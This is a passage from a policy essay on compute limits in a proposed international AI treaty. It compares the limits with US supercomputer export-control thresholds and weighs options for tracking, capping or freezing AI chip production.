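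- A B200 performs about 9,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, so the limit equals about 11,000 B200s.

For at least one real cluster, numerical precision determined whether it exceeded the limit. The 100,000 H100s that xAI had in Memphis in July 2024 could perform 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, just below the limit, and almost twice the limit at 8 bits.

The order counted low-precision operations in full, so the natural reading is that an owner should count each chip's speed in its fastest format. On that reading, the limit became stricter whenever manufacturers added a faster low-precision format, even for developers who did not use it. The H100s allowed under the limit could together perform about 5 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, compared with 2.5 × 10^19 for the B200s allowed and about 1.2 × 10^19 for the roughly 3,000 Rubin GPUs allowed. For a developer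 training at 16 bits, the same limit would have become about four times as strict in two generations.

President Trump revoked the order before Rubin existed. Even if the order had stayed in force, the mistake would have had little effect, because the owners of the extra clusters would only have had to file reports. In a treaty that prohibited clusters above the limit, the same wording could make a data centre illegal if its owner replaced old chips with new ones of the same total 16-bit speed.

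### What happened to the limits on computer exports

In the 1990s the United States measured computers for export control in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A company needed a licence to sell a computer above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. The table gives the main changes to that limit for those countries.

| Date | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
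| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. It rose fastest at the end, from 28,000 to 190,000 in 17 months. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which put the August 2000 limits into the regulations, gave "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry" as the reason. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001) argued that the next increase would promote national security and reduce unnecessary burdens on government and industry.

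GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* that officials had relaxed the limits because they believed computers below the new levels had become too widely available to control. But the officials had not explained which security interests the limits protected, or how countries of military concern could benefit from computers at each level. GAO could not assess the justification for a July 1999 increase in the limits.

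GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) made a more basic criticism, that the system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines and a foreign government could link many slower ones that needed no licence. People had already built clusters of readily available computers that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. One was at a research centre in India, a country subject to the limit. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told the auditors that the skills to build clusters were available worldwide, though running them was harder, because without a vendor's software staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

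Raising the limit to 70,000 MTOPS would not have solved the problem. Government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure because it didn't account for new processor designs or clusters. A Commerce Department committee had examined three alternatives, but none of them accounted for clusters either.

The increases continued regardless. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) judged that the government had not adequately justified the January 2001 increase. The official justification for the next increase focused on how widely available the computers were, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis. The general control list caught up in December 2003, when its limit rose from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in a single step, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

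### Replacing the measure

The government stopped using MTOPS in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure treated cheap, widely available machines as equal to specialised supercomputers. The measure also counted operations on short numbers, which ordinary processors could by then perform very quickly for video and sound. This overstated those processors' value for scientific computing by as much as a factor of two.

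The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counted only 64-bit floating-point operations. It multiplied the speed of each vector processor (a type used in specialised supercomputers) by 0.9 and the speed of any other processor by 0.3. The limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops was therefore equivalent to about 0.83 trillion operations per second for a vector machine and 2.5 trillion for any other. The Bureau cited a two-core Itanium chip, expected by the end of 2007, that would score 0.0384 weighted teraflops. A computer with 20 of them would cross the limit.

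Officials had also considered counting processors, or including the speed of memory and of the links between processors. They found that each option was either hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. The drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice between a count of chips, which is easy to check but depends on how "chip" is defined, and a more accurate measure, which needs more information from the manufacturer.

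GAO accepted that a new measure answered one of its recommendations, but it did not accept how the government had chosen the limit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had not documented how they chose 0.75. They had relied partly on a public list of the world's fastest computers, to which owners submitted their own entries. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions, and all but one would now need no licence.

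The Defense Department answered that analysing every possible military use was impractical, and that computers became obsolete after only three to six years. GAO replied that a machine the American government no longer found useful could still have military value to another country. GAO's reply applies equally to old AI chips and a fixed training threshold.

The limit kept rising under the new measure. A 2011 rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* raised it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security raised it again in 2016. For AI chips, the United States adopted total processing performance in 2023. Because AI developers depend on short operations, this measure counts them again, though officials had deliberately excluded them in 2006. A 64-bit measure would now be badly misleading for AI, because NVIDIA's 64-bit speeds have fallen since the H100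 while its 16-bit speeds have more than doubled.

### Would a treaty limit go the same way?

The United States used export controls to stay ahead of its rivals while letting its companies sell whatever those rivals could get elsewhere, so it made sense to raise the limits as ordinary computers improved. A treaty limit is instead meant to prevent a certain amount of training, however many people own the hardware for it.

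Several features of the proposed treaty would also make the limit harder to erode. The definition by Scher and colleagues covers chips that are in the same place, joined by fast connections or working on the same task, so owners could not avoid the limit by linking small machines, as they could in 2000. Foreign suppliers would be a weaker excuse for raising the limit when a few monitored factories make nearly all the chips. An American president could raise the export limit 60 days after sending Congress a report, but lasting changes to the treaty limit would require both the United States and China to agree.

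The history is still a reason to be careful in choosing a measure. The United States used three measures in less than 30 years, and each reflected what computers were good for when officials adopted it. The proposed treaty's limit already combines 16-bit speed, speed weighted by bits, memory and the speed of connections, and MIRI added one of these within a year of the proposal. A treaty with a permanent formula would probably fail sooner than one that fixed the aim (for example, that no unregistered group of chips should be able to complete a prohibited run in less than two years) and let technical staff update the formula.

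### Limiting the type of machine

Negotiators have faced the same problem with the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. If a new centrifuge does four times as much work as an old one, a government needs a quarter as many to produce enough material for a bomb in the same time. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited both the number and the types of centrifuge that Iran could use. A limit on numbers alone would have let Iran increase its capacity by replacing old centrifuges with better ones.

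A limit in H100-equivalents stops declared sites from exceeding a fixed amount of computing power as chips improve, but it does nothing about hidden sites, which can get smaller because they need fewer chips. To keep hidden sites from shrinking, a treaty has to control which new chips a violator can obtain, either by tracking every new chip or by preventing manufacturers from making faster ones.

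### Tracking every new chip

Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production and seven would keep a register of where chips are, but only two would cap production.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed. Monitoring would begin at the factories that make processors and their memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips are in a declared facility. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, production there would stop until they could. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chip, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Sales of chips between members would normally be approved, but sales of chip-making equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, because a factory can keep producing chips for years after its government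 leaves the agreement.

Scher and colleagues expect little disruption to the rest of the electronics industry. The factories that make AI chips also make chips for phones, but inspectors can recognise current AI chips by their large high-speed memory and their matrix units. Manufacturers could change these features, so the description of an AI chip would need regular revision.

Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which probably could not sign the treaty because many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Taiwan is not a party to, although it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a separate agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. China's own chip industry may be harder to cover, since its government would have to admit foreign inspectors to factories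 it has built partly to escape foreign control.

The direct cost of inspections looks manageable. Baker roughly calculates that a system covering only large-scale AI development in data centres would have a cost similar to or lower than what governments already accept for nuclear inspections. He adds that governments are probably less willing to pay for AI verification, because they give AI security a lower priority. He also notes that every strong system of nuclear verification grew out of a weaker one. Tracking only new chips, without any limit on training, would be a reasonable first version.

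According to Koopmanschap and Barten, controls on factories would hold up less well than tracking as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. A violator who needs less computing power can use simpler chips, and a secret factory to make them might eventually be feasible. Even then, the factory would be larger and easier to find than the hidden data centre it supplied.

### Capping or halting production

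Tracking does not limit how many chips a government holds at declared sites. A government that openly left the treaty could use all of them. At 40% utilisation, a million H100-equivalents could perform 10^25 operations in about seven hours and 10^27 in about 29 days. The 16-chip limit would not protect against this, because the chips would all be registered.

For this reason the draft allows the Executive Council to cap yearly production at enough to replace old chips and expand the stock modestly. If chips lasted four years and the council wanted to keep the world's stock at 20.2 million H100-equivalents, manufacturers could make about 5 million H100-equivalents a year, or 1.25 million Rubin GPUs. That is about half of what they added in 2025, when the stock roughly tripled to 15 million. Under such a cap, 3,250 H100-equivalents would remain 0.016% of the total, so the register would no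 longer need to become more accurate. The cap would have to be set in computing speed, because if it counted chips, the stock's total speed would still grow as faster chips replaced slower ones.

Scher and colleagues also consider a ban on all new AI chips, in case tracking fails. There would be no new chips to divert, but inspectors would still have to check that factories had stopped making them, and the world would lose the benefits of using more chips to run existing models. Destroying existing chips and dismantling the supply chain would go further. A government that left the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips for permitted uses and rely on inspections.

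A narrower option would let manufacturers keep making chips but forbid faster designs. If Rubin were the last generation, the number of chips needed to reach 10^25 operations in 90 days would stay at 804. If speed kept growing 36% a year, that number would fall to about 170 in five years. The freeze would keep the hidden site that inspectors have to find from shrinking, but after five years users of permitted models would need almost five times as many chips for the same work as they would without it, and probably much more electricity.

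A limit on hardware would also be hard to agree on. NVIDIA would have to stop at Rubin while Huawei, whose Ascend 920 is less than a quarter as fast at 16 bits, could keep improving its chips until it caught up. The United States might see that as giving away its lead. Manufacturers could also design around whatever feature the treaty limited. NVIDIA's H800, for example, had slower links between chips than the H100 but the same 16-bit speed. If the limit applied to each GPU, a manufacturer could divide a product into more GPUs and connect them more closely.

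Tracking chips is better than freezing chip designs as long as inspectors can follow nearly every chip, because tracking keeps new hardware away from violators without denying it to everyone else. A freeze makes sense mainly as a fallback if treaty members discover that new chips are going missing. By then some of the newest chips would already be in hidden sites, and the freeze could only stop later violators from getting anything faster.
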